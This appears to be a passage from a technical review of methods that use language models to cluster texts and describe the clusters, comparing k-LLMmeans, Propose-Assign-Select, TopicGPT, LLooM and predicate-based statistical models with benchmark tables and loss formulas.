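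Murray and colleagues used a quiz to compare written labels with lists of terms. Asking people which is better would not reveal much, since most would simply prefer the written label. An annotator saw a cluster's main journals and papers and picked from four labels, the correct one and three from randomly chosen clusters in the same field. The annotators did this for 50 clusters in each field, once with lists of terms and once with written labels. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

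| Field | Lists of terms | Written labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | 70% | 78% |
| Oncology and carcinogenesis | 90% | 82% |
| Artificial intelligence | 92% | 90% |
| Applied and developmental psychology | 94% | 82% |

Across the four fields, the annotators chose correctly 173 times out of 200 with the lists and 166 times with the written labels. Murray and colleagues conclude that written labels work as well as the lists, or nearly as well. This seems fair, although the lists did better in three of the four fields. Each field had 50 clusters, so the 12-point gap in psychology comes from six clusters.

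When annotators had a word list, they often solved the quiz by matching words. The list for one plant biology cluster began with "abscisic acid", which also appeared in the titles of two of the papers, so an annotator could pick the right list without knowing that abscisic acid is a plant hormone. With written labels, annotators worked out the subject first and then looked for papers that fitted it. The quiz therefore probably overstates how much the lists help people understand the clusters. Annotators also reported that the lists took longer, but nobody timed them.

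The test also makes both kinds of label look better than they are. The annotators saw the same journals and papers that GPT-4o was given to write the labels, rather than held-out papers. The wrong answer choices came from random clusters in the field, which are usually easier to rule out than close neighbours. The annotators were some of the paper's own authors. When two of them answered the same 50 questions about plant biology, they chose the same label for only 38.

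### Does the model need the clusters?

A language model could also read the whole collection and form the groups itself. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested how well this works on the 100 published literature reviews they used to compare human and machine descriptions. They reran each review's original search, which returned a median of 492 papers. They then linked papers that cite the same earlier work and used the Louvain algorithm, which looks for densely linked groups in a network, to form as many clusters as the human reviewers had described. In a second version of the test, they linked papers that cite each other.

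Six procedures gave the language model different amounts of help. The table shows how well the resulting descriptions sort the papers back into the Louvain clusters, measured by the median adjusted Rand index (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| What the model receives | Shared references | Direct citations |
|---|---|---|
| The search query only | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| All titles and abstracts | 0.08 | 0.13 |
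| The same, but it first selects papers for each cluster | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| All titles and abstracts, sorted into clusters | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| The same, but it first selects papers within each cluster | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| The ten most strongly linked papers in each cluster | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Giving the language model the papers to read helped only a little, but also telling it which papers belonged together led to a large improvement. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found the same general pattern with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a subset of 20 reviews. They conclude that an algorithm should form the clusters and a language model should describe them.

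The comparison is partly circular because the last three procedures gave the model the Louvain clusters, and the index then measured agreement with those same clusters. The result shows that language models don't reproduce citation clusters by reading abstracts, but it doesn't show that their own groupings are worse for a reader.

A second measure depends less on the clusters. It is the average similarity between each sentence in the papers and the most similar sentence in the descriptions. For shared references, the median was 0.41 both with only the query and with all the papers, but 0.45 when the papers were already in clusters. Both differences are small, but they suggest that sorting the papers first helps the model cover more of what is in them.

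An index of 0.18 is low even with the clusters given, probably because the clusters come from the papers' reference lists, while the test assigns each paper by comparing its abstract with the descriptions. Two papers can cite the same literature but be about quite different things, and then no description of their common subject will place them in the same cluster.

Ten papers per cluster worked nearly as well as all of them, and slightly better for direct citations. Two human evaluators read 25 descriptions from each procedure and preferred those based on the ten most strongly linked papers. They rated the published human descriptions below those from all three procedures that used the clusters. The sample is small, but it supports the usual practice of showing the model a few central examples.

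### Putting the summary back into K-means

In all of these procedures the description comes last and does not affect the clusters. k-LLMmeans, a method by Diaz-Rodriguez, uses it to improve them. It runs K-means as usual, but at certain steps it replaces each centroid with the embedding of a written summary:

$$\mu_j=\text{Embedding}\big(f_{\text{LLM}}(p_j)\big)$$

Here $p_j$ is a prompt containing an instruction and some or all of the texts in cluster $j$, and $f_{\text{LLM}}(p_j)$ is the language model's reply. For a collection of banking questions, the instruction was "Write a single question that represents the cluster concisely." The same model embeds the texts and the summary, so the program can measure the distance between them. The program then assigns each text to its nearest centroid and continues with ordinary K-means until the next summary.

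Suppose a cluster contains forty questions about lost cards and ten about travel insurance. The average lies between the two groups. A summary that mentions only lost cards puts the centroid close to the forty, and at the next step the insurance questions may move to a better cluster. Unlike an ordinary K-means step, using a summary can increase the sum of squared distances, which lets the procedure leave a poor division. A bad summary has an effect similar to restarting K-means from poor centroids.

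Each round of summaries takes one language model call per cluster, however many texts there are. Diaz-Rodriguez ran 120 steps with one or five rounds of summaries. CLINC, a collection of 4,500 requests to a virtual assistant, has 150 categories, so five rounds take 750 calls. With GPT-4o, processing each test collection cost less than a dollar and took about a minute.

A version called k-NLPmeans uses no language model and instead summarizes a cluster by picking five of its sentences with an older technique. One such technique picks the sentences closest to the centroid, and another, latent semantic analysis (LSA), picks those that contribute most to the main directions in which the embeddings vary. The table gives the clustering accuracy, in percent, of both methods and three others with the same embedding model. Bank77 contains questions to a bank, GoEmo contains social media posts sorted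 by emotion, and MASSIVE contains requests to a virtual assistant, which have both broad domains and narrower intents.

| Method | Bank77 | CLINC | GoEmo | MASSIVE, domains | MASSIVE, intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 66.2 | 77.3 | 20.7 | 59.4 | 52.9 |
| k-NLPmeans (LSA, five rounds) | 67.1 | 80.2 | 22.3 | 63.3 | 55.3 |
| k-LLMmeans (ten texts per prompt, five rounds) | 67.9 | 80.2 | 24.2 | 63.2 | 56.7 |
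| Agglomerative clustering | 69.9 | 81.0 | 15.8 | 62.8 | 56.6 |
| BERTopic | 71.2 | 79.0 | 18.2 | 36.1 | 54.8 |

k-LLMmeans is better than K-means on every collection, by between 1.7 and 3.8 points. The gain on Bank77 is slightly smaller than the standard deviation of K-means from one run to another, which was 1.8 points. On GoEmo the gain of 3.5 points is more than three times the standard deviation. The table shows the strongest of four versions of k-LLMmeans. The version that put whole clusters in the prompt, also with five rounds, was only half a point better than K-means on Bank77.

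On several collections, most of the benefit seems to come from moving the centroid to a representative piece of text, whether or not a language model wrote it. k-NLPmeans does just as well without a language model on CLINC and on the MASSIVE domains, and it achieves about half or more of the gain on the other three. The language model helps most on GoEmo, perhaps because people who are angry or grateful don't often name the emotion, so no sentence in the cluster describes what the posts have in common.

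Agglomerative clustering, a much older method, starts with every text in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. It beats both new methods on Bank77 and CLINC but is the worst of the five on GoEmo. BERTopic is the best on Bank77 but far behind on the MASSIVE domains. A user who only wants accurate clusters would have to try several methods.

Applying k-NLPmeans or k-LLMmeans to BERTopic's embeddings gave the highest accuracy on Bank77, about 76%. But Diaz-Rodriguez does not report plain K-means on those embeddings, so some of that accuracy may come from the embeddings rather than the summaries.

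Some methods that make more calls to a language model do considerably better than k-LLMmeans. With a different embedding model and GPT-3.5, k-LLMmeans was 76.0% accurate on CLINC and 23.9% on GoEmo. ClusterLLM, which uses a language model's judgements to fine-tune the embeddings, reached 83.8% and 26.8%. LLMEdgeRefine, which has a language model reassign texts at the edges of clusters, reached 86.8% and 34.8%, although it also used stronger embeddings. It made 1,350 calls on CLINC, less than twice as many as k-LLMmeans. On the MASSIVE domains, k-LLMmeans matched the best of these methods with a tenth of the calls.

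The fixed number of calls matters more for large collections. Diaz-Rodriguez also clustered 205,943 posts from 35 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, a year at a time and in batches of about 10,000, with no more than 3,850 calls in total. For the posts from 2021, k-LLMmeans assigned 73.5% to the right site, compared with 67.7% for K-means on the whole year at once. k-NLPmeans assigned only 67.9% correctly here. Posts on these sites are messier than short banking questions, and a few sentences copied from them probably make a poor summary.

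The summaries also make the process easier to follow, because they show what each cluster was about at each round. However, the ordinary K-means steps after a summary can still move texts between clusters. With one round, the summary comes halfway through the 120 steps, so it describes the clusters at that point. To label the final clusters, the model would need to summarise them again at the end.

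### Fluent labels for incoherent clusters

The main weakness of adding descriptions after clustering is that a language model asked to title ten unrelated texts will usually write a title anyway. Readers can often see when a list of keywords is unrelated, but a sentence about an incoherent cluster can read as well as one about a coherent cluster. Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues (2026), in *LangLasso*, call this risk "misleading fluency".

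Another topic from Khandelwal's BBC articles shows the problem. The four selections of summaries produced these labels:

- "Rising from Disaster: Economic Impact of Natural Disasters"
- "Global Manufacturing Cost Reduction"
- "Legal Professionals Against Indefinite Detention"
- "UK Economic Slowdown Forecasted"

Any one of these labels would look like a reasonable name for a group of news stories, so someone who ran the program only once would have no reason to doubt it. Together, the labels suggest that the topic has no common subject, or at least that no selection of ten summaries represents it.

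Buchmüller and colleagues found something similar with tables of data. In their program, LangLasso, a user draws a line around a group of points on a map, and GPT-5-mini explains how the selected items differ from the rest. One test used measurements of 333 penguins of three species. The model described the clear groups well, for example by the greater body mass and longer flippers of Gentoo penguins. But one group in the middle of the map contained several species, and none of the explanations identified this. They mentioned "broad variability" or "morphological diversity", which sounds like a finding about the penguins. (The six attributes in the table did not include species, so the model would have had to work it out.)

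The same tests suggest that calculating statistics first partly solves the problem. GPT-5-mini was most reliable when the program gave it averages, ranges and counts for the selected items and the others. With a 20% sample of the raw data, it tended to call something "very common" where the statistics showed 100%, and it once reported a wrong value for a column. Text has no equally simple table of statistics, but the share of texts that fit a description could serve a similar purpose.

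A smooth summary can hide unsupported details and omissions as well as incoherence. In another of Diaz-Rodriguez's examples, customers complain that an app keeps crashing, and the summary adds that this happens "on Android", which none of them mentioned. In a third, two people want to book train tickets and another wants to cancel one for a refund, but the summary mentions only booking. A reader who sees only the summaries can't detect either mistake.

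Two fairly easy checks can help find doubtful clusters. The first is to write several descriptions from different samples and see whether they agree. For a newsgroup topic about the 1993 siege at Waco, Texas, three of Khandelwal's four labels mentioned the siege, which suggests that the topic has a real subject. The second is to look at the held-out test results for each cluster. If a third of a cluster is about natural disasters and the description covers only that third, the judge will probably assign most of the other texts to other clusters. A low score can also mean that another cluster is very similar, so someone still has to read some of the texts.

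If the cluster turns out to be a mixture, a better label won't fix it. Murray and colleagues point out that the quality of the clusters arguably limits the quality of any label. An accurate description of the BBC topic would be something like "stories about disasters, detention without trial and the economy". The user would then have to cluster the articles again or use a method in which the description determines which texts belong.

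## Writing the descriptions first and sorting texts by them

A language model can also write the descriptions before there are any clusters. Wang, Shang and Zhong, whose benchmark results came up earlier, built an algorithm called Propose-Assign-Select on this idea. The user supplies the texts, the number of clusters K and a goal in ordinary language, such as "I want to cluster based on sentiment". The algorithm then works in three stages:

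1. Propose. The proposer reads the goal and a random sample of the texts, and suggests eight predicates. It gets new samples until there are about 30 to 50 candidates.
2. Assign. The assigner takes one predicate and one text at a time and answers whether the predicate is true of the text. Its instructions are to answer "No" when uncertain.
3. Select. An optimisation program picks K of the candidates so that, as far as possible, exactly one of them is true of each text.

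The proposer receives only samples, which may leave out some kinds of text. After each round, the program therefore collects the texts that no candidate fits and gives them to the proposer to generate more candidates. Wang and colleagues ran five rounds.

### Choosing K predicates

The assigner's answers form a table of 0s and 1s, with a row for each text and a column for each candidate. For any selection of K candidates, let $m_x$ be the number of selected predicates that are true of text $x$. The loss for that text is

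$$f_\lambda(m_x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m_x=0\\ 0 & \text{if } m_x=1\\ \lambda(m_x-1) & \text{if } m_x>1\end{cases}$$

and the program looks for the selection with the smallest total. The user sets $\lambda$, the penalty for overlaps. At $\lambda$ = 0.5, missing a text costs as much as covering it three times.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with five texts and four candidate descriptions. The first, "conveys happiness", is true of text b, which is about peace of mind after yoga.

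| Text | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| e | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose K = 3. Candidates 1, 2 and 3 cover each text exactly once, so the loss is 0. Candidates 1, 2 and 4 miss text d and cover text e twice, so at $\lambda$ = 0.5 the loss is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The other two possible selections have losses of 1.5 and 2.

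With 30 candidates and K = 8 there are about 5.9 million selections, too many to compare by hand. Integer linear programming is a standard technique for such problems, but it needs a linear formula, and this loss has a kink at $m_x=1$. Wang and colleagues get around this by giving each text a penalty $a_x$ with two constraints:

$$a_x\ge 1-m_x,\qquad a_x\ge\lambda(m_x-1)$$

Minimising the sum of the penalties makes each one equal to the larger of the two right-hand sides, which is the loss above. The problem is hard in theory, but existing software finds a reasonable selection in practice.

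A low loss doesn't guarantee useful clusters. A set made up of "is a piece of writing" and seven predicates that are true of almost no texts would have a loss close to 0, because nearly every text would match exactly one predicate. The method relies on the proposer not to suggest predicates that general.

The user also has to choose K. In a variant without a fixed K, each selected predicate adds 10 to the loss, so the program includes a predicate only if it reduces the rest of the loss by more than 10. On DBPedia, this variant chose 8 predicates instead of 14. For each reference category, the best-matching predicate was true of 59% of the texts on average, compared with 62% with a fixed K.

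### How much the rounds and the selection step help

Wang and colleagues tested simpler versions of the algorithm. The table gives the average F1 score in percent. "Greedy" means choosing predicates one after another to cover as many texts as possible.

| Version | AG News | DBPedia | *New York Times*, topics | *New York Times*, locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 87 | 71 | 70 | 76 |
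| One round only | 88 | 60 | 48 | 77 |
| No overlap penalty ($\lambda$ = 0) | 74 | 71 | 57 | 72 |
| Greedy selection | 70 | 65 | 55 | 68 |

More rounds make a large difference for DBPedia (14 categories) and the newspaper's topics (9 categories). AG News has only four categories, and one round finds them all. One round is also enough for the ten locations, perhaps because countries are easy to think of once the goal mentions location. The overlap penalty adds 13 points on both AG News and the newspaper's topics but none on DBPedia.

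The selection step also loses some good candidates. In a separate test on DBPedia with 128 candidates, the best candidate for each category was true of 80% of that category's texts on average before selection and 62% after. Part of the drop comes from avoiding overlap. "Entertainment" was the best match for artists, albums, films and written works alike, so a predicate like "film" is more useful even though it covers fewer texts. But in one run the best match left for educational institutions was "language", which was true of only 18% of them.

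### Stating the goal

Wang and colleagues wrote goals for 12 collections without reference categories, such as sorting comments on machine-written summaries by type of error, or arguments against spanking by type of argument. For these collections, they asked for more detailed predicates, each with a definition and an example. They then built a tree of finer categories by running the algorithm again inside every cluster of more than 20 texts, with the cluster's description added to the goal. *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search* (2025) applies the same idea to images, grouping them by a criterion that the user states in a sentence.

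The categories don't always fit the goal. One category of arguments against spanking was "employs rhetorical questions", which describes style. The algorithm can't filter out such categories because only the proposer is given the goal. The assigner checks whether a predicate is true of a text, and the selection step counts texts, so an off-goal predicate can be selected if it covers texts that the others miss.

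Sometimes the proposer doesn't follow the goal. When the goal was to cluster by writing style, GPT-3.5 suggested "has a writing style of health and wellness advice", which is a topic. GPT-4 did better and described rap as "using rhymes and rhythm".

In *Agentic Clustering*, Löwe and Silcock (2026) tested a newer system with and without a stated goal. Without the goal, the adjusted Rand index fell by 0.05 on average over seven benchmark collections. The entire drop came from CLINC, the requests to a virtual assistant, where the index fell from 0.81 to 0.39. On the other six, the average was slightly higher without a goal. The system's results also vary most from run to run on CLINC, so the benefit of stating a goal is uncertain. These benchmarks may be a poor test, since most of them use categories that a model would probably produce without being given a goal.

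Some users know in advance which distinctions they want. In *Goal-driven Variant Categorization* (Calegari and Amyot, 2026), an analyst draws a diagram of an organisation's goals and the alternative ways to meet them. For traffic fines, the diagram has five possible endings, including prompt payment, late payment and an appeal to a judge. A language model writes a category for each ending and sorts case histories into these categories, but it may not add others. This keeps the categories on the subject, but the analyst must draw the diagram first.

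### TopicGPT: a list that grows

TopicGPT (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) starts with two topics that a person has written, each with a label and a sentence, such as "Trade: Mentions the exchange of capital, goods, and services". These examples show GPT-4 how broad a topic should be. GPT-4 then reads one document at a time and either chooses a topic from the list or adds a new one. The method has no optimisation step. GPT-4 read only 1,000 bills from a collection of 32,661 US bills, and Pham and colleagues suggest stopping once 200 documents have produced no new topics.

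The next step shortens the list of topics. The program finds pairs of topics with similar embeddings, GPT-4 merges those that mean nearly the same thing, and the program deletes topics that came up rarely. For the bills, this reduced 79 topics to 24, but one of those removed was "Culture", a real category with only 23 bills.

A cheaper model sorts the documents. It is given each document with the whole list of topics, assigns the document one or more of them, and quotes a passage in support. This takes one call per document, whereas Propose-Assign-Select needs one for every pair of text and predicate, or 60,000 calls for 2,000 texts and 30 candidate predicates. Readers can use the quotations to check the assignments.

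Pham and colleagues object to choosing topics by coverage because this can remove a topic that often appears in the same texts as another but has a different meaning. For example, bills about farm exports concern both agriculture and trade. Propose-Assign-Select would count these bills as overlap and could drop one of the topics, while TopicGPT can keep both.

But the length of TopicGPT's list depends on details that shouldn't matter much. Putting the same 1,000 bills in a different order produced 118 topics before merging instead of 79, and adding three example topics raised the number to 123. The choice of model matters even more. GPT-3.5 produced 151 topics, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, produced 1,418, most of them too specific.

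### LLooM: concepts from fragments of text

In *Concept Induction*, Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024) wanted descriptions more specific than a typical topic. Their program, LLooM, uses a language model to reduce each text to a few short bullet points. It then clusters the bullet points by their embeddings, so different parts of one text can end up in different groups.

GPT-4 reads each group of bullet points, formed with the help of embeddings, and looks for patterns that some of the points share. It doesn't have to find a title for the whole group, so it is less likely to invent a common subject for unrelated material. For each pattern it writes a short name and a question, such as "Does the text example criticize feminism?" A model then answers every question for every text on a five-point scale, and these answers, rather than the embeddings, determine which texts match each pattern. Lam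 and colleagues counted only "strongly agree" as a match.

LLooM can run further rounds on texts that match no concept or match only generic ones, meaning concepts that fit at least half the collection. Including the second group partly guards against descriptions like "is a piece of writing". A user can steer the program with a seed term such as "social issues", which goes into the prompts for both the summaries and the concepts.

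### Texts that fit no description

On the 12 collections without reference categories, Propose-Assign-Select with K = 8 placed 66% of the texts in at least one cluster and 60% in exactly one, whereas K-means and LDA place every text. Wang and colleagues call this incomplete coverage a key limitation, but they argue that leaving a text out can be better than forcing it into an incoherent group and creating "a delusion of 100% coverage".

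The argument holds for a text that has little in common with the others. But a text can also be left over because its group was not among the eight, or because the assigner made a mistake. On DBPedia, the assigner missed an average of 39% of the articles in each category, even with the correct descriptions. Claude v1.3, which assigned texts in the 12 open-ended collections, may have missed fewer, but the instruction to answer "No" when uncertain makes such mistakes more likely.

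Other systems leave out far fewer texts. In four case studies, LLooM's concepts covered 93% of the texts on average, compared with 77.7% for BERTopic, though LLooM had up to 20 concepts and no penalty for overlap. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) sorted 214,646 claims into eight topics, which covered 91.5% of them, and put the rest in "other". Eight categories can therefore cover nearly all the texts if they are broad enough, but more specific descriptions will probably leave more texts out.

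High coverage doesn't mean that the texts are sorted correctly either. In *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025), the model's choice of topic matched a manual check for only 52.5% of 303 abstracts. The check allowed one topic per abstract, so some disagreements may be over abstracts that fit two.

The best test of the argument is a collection in which some texts fit no category. CLINC has 1,000 requests that fit none of its 150 categories, and the system of Löwe and Silcock is allowed to answer "none". It put 109 of these requests into clusters in one run and 711 in another, after creating categories such as "general knowledge / trivia" and "household how-to". Over three runs, the adjusted Rand index had a standard deviation of 0.23 on the whole collection, but only 0.014 on the requests that have a category.

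This only partly supports Wang and colleagues. A system that can leave texts out can avoid bad placements, but which texts it leaves out may depend heavily on the run. Trivia questions also make a sensible cluster, even though it counts as an error on the benchmark. Someone has to read the texts left out to learn what they are. In the traffic data, for instance, Calegari and Amyot found a fine that fitted none of the five endings because nobody had paid or appealed it yet.

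### Duplicates and the right level of detail

The overlap penalty in Propose-Assign-Select discourages duplicates only within one run. For example, "discusses the cycle of violence" appears on the first and second levels of the tree of arguments against spanking. LLooM has no such penalty. Its 20 concepts for a set of posts about feminism included both "Gender inequality" and "Gender inequality and discrimination", as well as three about stereotypes. When a researcher grouped the concepts that overlapped in meaning, 10 distinct ones remained.

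Merging duplicates automatically is harder than it looks. *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) gives two pairs of legal topics:

- "Tax Assessment Objections" and "Taxation Objection Appeals" are duplicates, and their embeddings have a similarity of 0.861.
- "Contract Interpretation Principles" and "Statutory Interpretation Principles" are different doctrines, but their similarity is higher, at 0.893.

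No similarity threshold can merge the first pair and keep the second apart. When a language model merges topics repeatedly, each merger makes a topic broader and more likely to absorb the next. In one case, a single topic absorbed five unrelated ones. *Similar but Not Redundant* therefore uses embeddings only to suggest pairs and lets a language model decline to merge them. TopicGPT does something similar.

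Newer language models still have trouble choosing how detailed the categories should be. Löwe and Silcock reran TopicGPT with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5-mini but without example topics. It found 5 topics in a collection of banking questions with 77 categories. Another method that writes its categories before sorting the texts found 131. The test put TopicGPT at somewhat of a disadvantage, because its example topics are meant to show the right level of detail.

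Their own system lets the user give a range for the number of clusters. Six or seven proposers then draft categories from different samples, each with its own instructions, such as to split finely or to group by action. One model merges the drafts, and others test the result on unseen texts and look for overlaps and gaps. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the proposers, since skipping all the later checks lowered the adjusted Rand index by only 0.01. The checks corrected far more when each proposer had read half as many texts. Without a range, the system found 35 clusters in a set of questions from 121 Stack Exchange sites.

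Several systems from 2025 go through the texts in a single loop, without choosing K in advance. In *Unsupervised Clustering with a Large Language Model Using Controlled Generation*, Kuligin and Tschochohei (2025) use a model to compare each text with the descriptions of the existing clusters. If the text is similar to one, it joins that cluster, and the model can revise the description. Otherwise, the text starts a new cluster. At the end, texts in very small clusters can move to larger ones. *LLM-MemCluster* (2025) also keeps a memory of the clusters and sets K as it goes, but it assigns every text to a cluster. It's unclear whether such loops are more stable than older methods. *Unsupervised text clustering with large language models* reports a stability score of 0.174 on posts from cancer forums and calls it high, but the scores for K-means and other traditional methods ranged from 0.008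 to 0.385.

### Costs

In the earlier systems, sorting the texts was usually the largest expense. A LLooM run on about 200 texts cost $1.44 on average, and four fifths of that was for scoring texts against concepts. TopicGPT cost $88 for the bills, including $48 to sort about 15,000 of them. It cost $155 for a smaller set of Wikipedia articles, which are much longer.

In Löwe and Silcock's system, by contrast, sorting the texts was the cheaper step. GPT-5-mini sorted all seven collections, about 82,000 mostly short texts, for $22, while writing and checking the categories with Claude Opus 4.7 would have cost between $224 and $292 at standard rates. They used a flat $100 subscription instead. TopicGPT cost about $97 in total on the same collections. Claude reads only samples of the texts, so the cost of writing and checking the categories rises with the number of clusters but not with the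 number of texts.

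## Fitting descriptions as the parameters of a statistical model

Propose-Assign-Select can choose only among the candidate descriptions it gets from random samples of the texts. Zhong and colleagues first use a statistical model to find which texts a missing description should cover, and then ask a language model to put that description into words. Their model's parameters, the quantities that a fitting procedure adjusts to match the data, are predicates, phrases such as "discusses the U.S. Election", rather than centroids, so a user can read the fitted model directly.

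### A distribution over the texts

The model is built from a probability distribution over the texts in the collection. It has K predicates $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$, each with a weight, and the probability of a text $x$ is

$$p(x\mid\vec\phi,w)=\frac{e^{\,w\cdot[\![\vec\phi]\!](x)}}{\sum_{x'\in X}e^{\,w\cdot[\![\vec\phi]\!](x')}}$$

The exponent $w\cdot[\![\vec\phi]\!](x)$ is the sum of the weights of the predicates that are true of $x$. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

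In an example from Zhong and colleagues, "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" a weight of 3. Suppose the collection has only four texts, one of each kind:

| Text | Exponent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| English, not about sport | −5 | 0.0003 |
| English, about sport | −2 | 0.006 |
| Not English, not about sport | 0 | 0.047 |
| Not English, about sport | 3 | 0.946 |

Texts that fit a predicate become more probable if the predicate's weight is positive and less probable if it is negative. Unlike LDA, which models how words are generated, the model only distributes probability over existing texts.

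The same distribution can be used in several kinds of model, as the normal distribution is in older statistics. Zhong and colleagues use it for clustering and for modeling texts that change over time, and they use the same 0 and 1 values in a classifier. The models differ mainly in how they set the weights.

### How the distribution becomes clustering

For clustering, each text has its own weights. If text $x$ belongs to cluster $k$, its weight on the predicate $\phi_k$ is a large number $\tau$ and its other weights are 0. With $\tau$ = 10 and a predicate that is true of 20 texts out of 100, each of the 20 is about 22,000 times as probable as each of the other 80. As $\tau$ grows without limit, the probability of each of the 20 approaches 1/20 and the probability of each of the others approaches 0.

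Fitting the model means making the observed texts as probable as possible. In practice the program minimises the loss, which is the sum of $-\ln p$ over all texts. A text that fits none of the predicates would have a probability of 0 and an infinite loss, so Zhong and colleagues add a background cluster that contains every text with equal probability. If $n_k$ is the number of texts that $\phi_k$ is true of and $N$ is the size of the collection, the loss for one text works out as

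$$\ell(x)=\min\big(\{\ln N\}\cup\{\ln n_k:[\![\phi_k]\!](x)=1\}\big)$$

So a text goes to the smallest cluster whose description fits it, or to the background if none does.

With 100 texts, a text in a 20-member cluster costs ln 20 = 3.00, and a text in the background costs ln 100 = 4.61. The predicate therefore saves 1.61 for each of its 20 texts, or 32.2 in total. In general, a single predicate that is true of $n$ texts saves $n\ln(100/n)$:

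| Texts that fit the predicate | Total saving |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 15.0 |
| 20 | 32.2 |
| 37 | 36.8 |
| 50 | 34.7 |
| 90 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 0 |

The saving is largest near $n$ = 37 (exactly, at 100/e). A very narrow predicate saves a lot per text but applies to few texts, and a very broad one saves almost nothing per text even though it applies to many. The predicate "is a piece of writing", which could pass the selection step of Propose-Assign-Select, saves nothing here.

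When there are several predicates, the best number of texts for each to cover depends on K. Five predicates that each cover a different 20 texts reduce the loss by 161. If one covers 80 texts and the other four cover 5 each, they reduce it by only 78, although every text has exactly one description in both cases. The loss is therefore lower for clusters of similar size, which may be a disadvantage when the real categories are very unequal. With K = 2, the lowest possible loss leaves about a quarter of the texts in the background. Two non-overlapping predicates with 37 texts each reduce the loss by 74, while a pair that divides the whole collection in half reduces it by 69.

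The formula has no explicit penalty for overlap, but a predicate that overlaps with another reduces the loss less, and an exact duplicate doesn't reduce it at all. Suppose one predicate is true of 40 texts and another is true of 20 of them. The 20 texts move to the smaller cluster, where each adds 3.00 to the loss instead of 3.69, so the second predicate reduces the loss by 13.9. If its 20 texts had come from the background instead, it would have reduced the loss by 32.2.

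### Finding the predicates

The program has to find K phrases with a low loss. For numerical parameters, the usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This method can't adjust a phrase such as "is sports-related", because phrases are discrete and can't change by arbitrarily small amounts.

Zhong and colleagues therefore replace each predicate temporarily with a vector $\tilde\phi_k$ of the same length as the text embeddings. In place of a 0 or 1 from the assigner, the program uses the similarity $\tilde\phi_k\cdot e_x$ between this vector and the embedding of the text. The hope is that the vector for "is sports-related" will point in the direction that sports texts share. Leaving aside the background cluster, the loss for a text in cluster $k$ becomes

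$$-\tau\,\tilde\phi_k\cdot e_x+\ln\sum_{x'\in X}e^{\,\tau\,\tilde\phi_k\cdot e_{x'}}$$

The first term is lower when the vector is close to the texts in its own cluster, and the second is lower when the vector is far from texts in general. A K-means centroid is only the average of its members, whereas this vector also moves away from what its members share with the rest of the collection.

The whole algorithm goes as follows:

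1. Start each of the K vectors at the embedding of a random text.
2. Assign every text to the cluster that makes it most probable, then improve the vectors by gradient descent. Do this ten times.
3. For each vector, draw a sample of texts, sort them by their similarity to the vector, and show the sorted list to the proposer. Ask it what kinds of text tend to come late in the list.
4. Have the assigner check each suggestion on the sampled texts. Keep the five suggestions whose denotations correlate best with the similarities, and use the best one as the predicate.
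5. Find the least useful predicate, the one whose removal would raise the loss least. Fit a new vector in its place, starting from a random text and leaving the other predicates as they are, and turn this vector into five new candidates.
6. Keep the candidate that gives the lowest loss, or the old predicate if none is better. Go back to step 5.

Zhong and colleagues call converting a vector into a phrase "discretisation" and the loop in steps 5 and 6 "refinement". Refinement can't increase the loss, because it replaces a predicate only if the new one lowers the loss.

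The correlation in step 4 removes suggestions that sound plausible but don't match the vector. Suppose the sample has these five texts and the proposer suggests three predicates:

| Text | Similarity to the vector | "Has a topic of sports" | "Is about football" | "Mentions a sum of money" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vote on the budget | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A recipe | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A film review | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
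| A tennis final | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A footballer's transfer fee | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with similarity | | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

A proposer that used only the last text might have suggested any of the three descriptions. The tennis final counts against "is about football", and the budget vote counts against "mentions a sum of money".

The user can steer the result through the proposer's prompt. For a collection of mathematics problems, Zhong and colleagues asked for clusters based on "the type of skills required to solve them", with K = 5. The method returned predicates about algebraic manipulation, probability or combinatorics, geometric reasoning, number theory, and calculus or limits. These match the collection's own five subjects well (algebra, counting and probability, geometry, number theory and precalculus). A geometry problem usually contains neither "geometric" nor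 "reasoning", so a method that takes its labels from words in the texts would be unlikely to produce this description.

However, only the proposer receives the instruction. The embeddings and the loss don't change, so if the vectors group the problems by something other than skill, the proposer has to find a skill that happens to match those groups.

The prompt for another collection, which contains questions to a chatbot, also restricts the form of the descriptions. Each description must be fairly objective, which excludes "is surprising" because people disagree about what surprises them. It must also be true or false of a single text, so "uses polite language" is acceptable but "uses more polite language" is not.

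### Which steps improve the result

Zhong and colleagues tested the algorithm on their five clustering collections, then tested it again with one part removed at a time. The proposer was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the assigner was Flan-T5-XL, both now several generations old. The table gives averages over the five collections, and each result is an average of five runs.

| Version | F1 | Surface similarity |
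|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| One-hot text vectors | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| No refinement | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| No continuous step | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Full method | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Direct prompting means showing the proposer samples of the texts and asking for predicates until there are K of them. The resulting predicates were often about the right subject but picked out the wrong texts. On US bills, for example, direct prompting had a surface similarity of 0.47, close to the full method's 0.52, but an F1 score of only 0.16, compared with 0.45. Fitting vectors and describing each one once, without refinement, roughly doubled the average F1 score.

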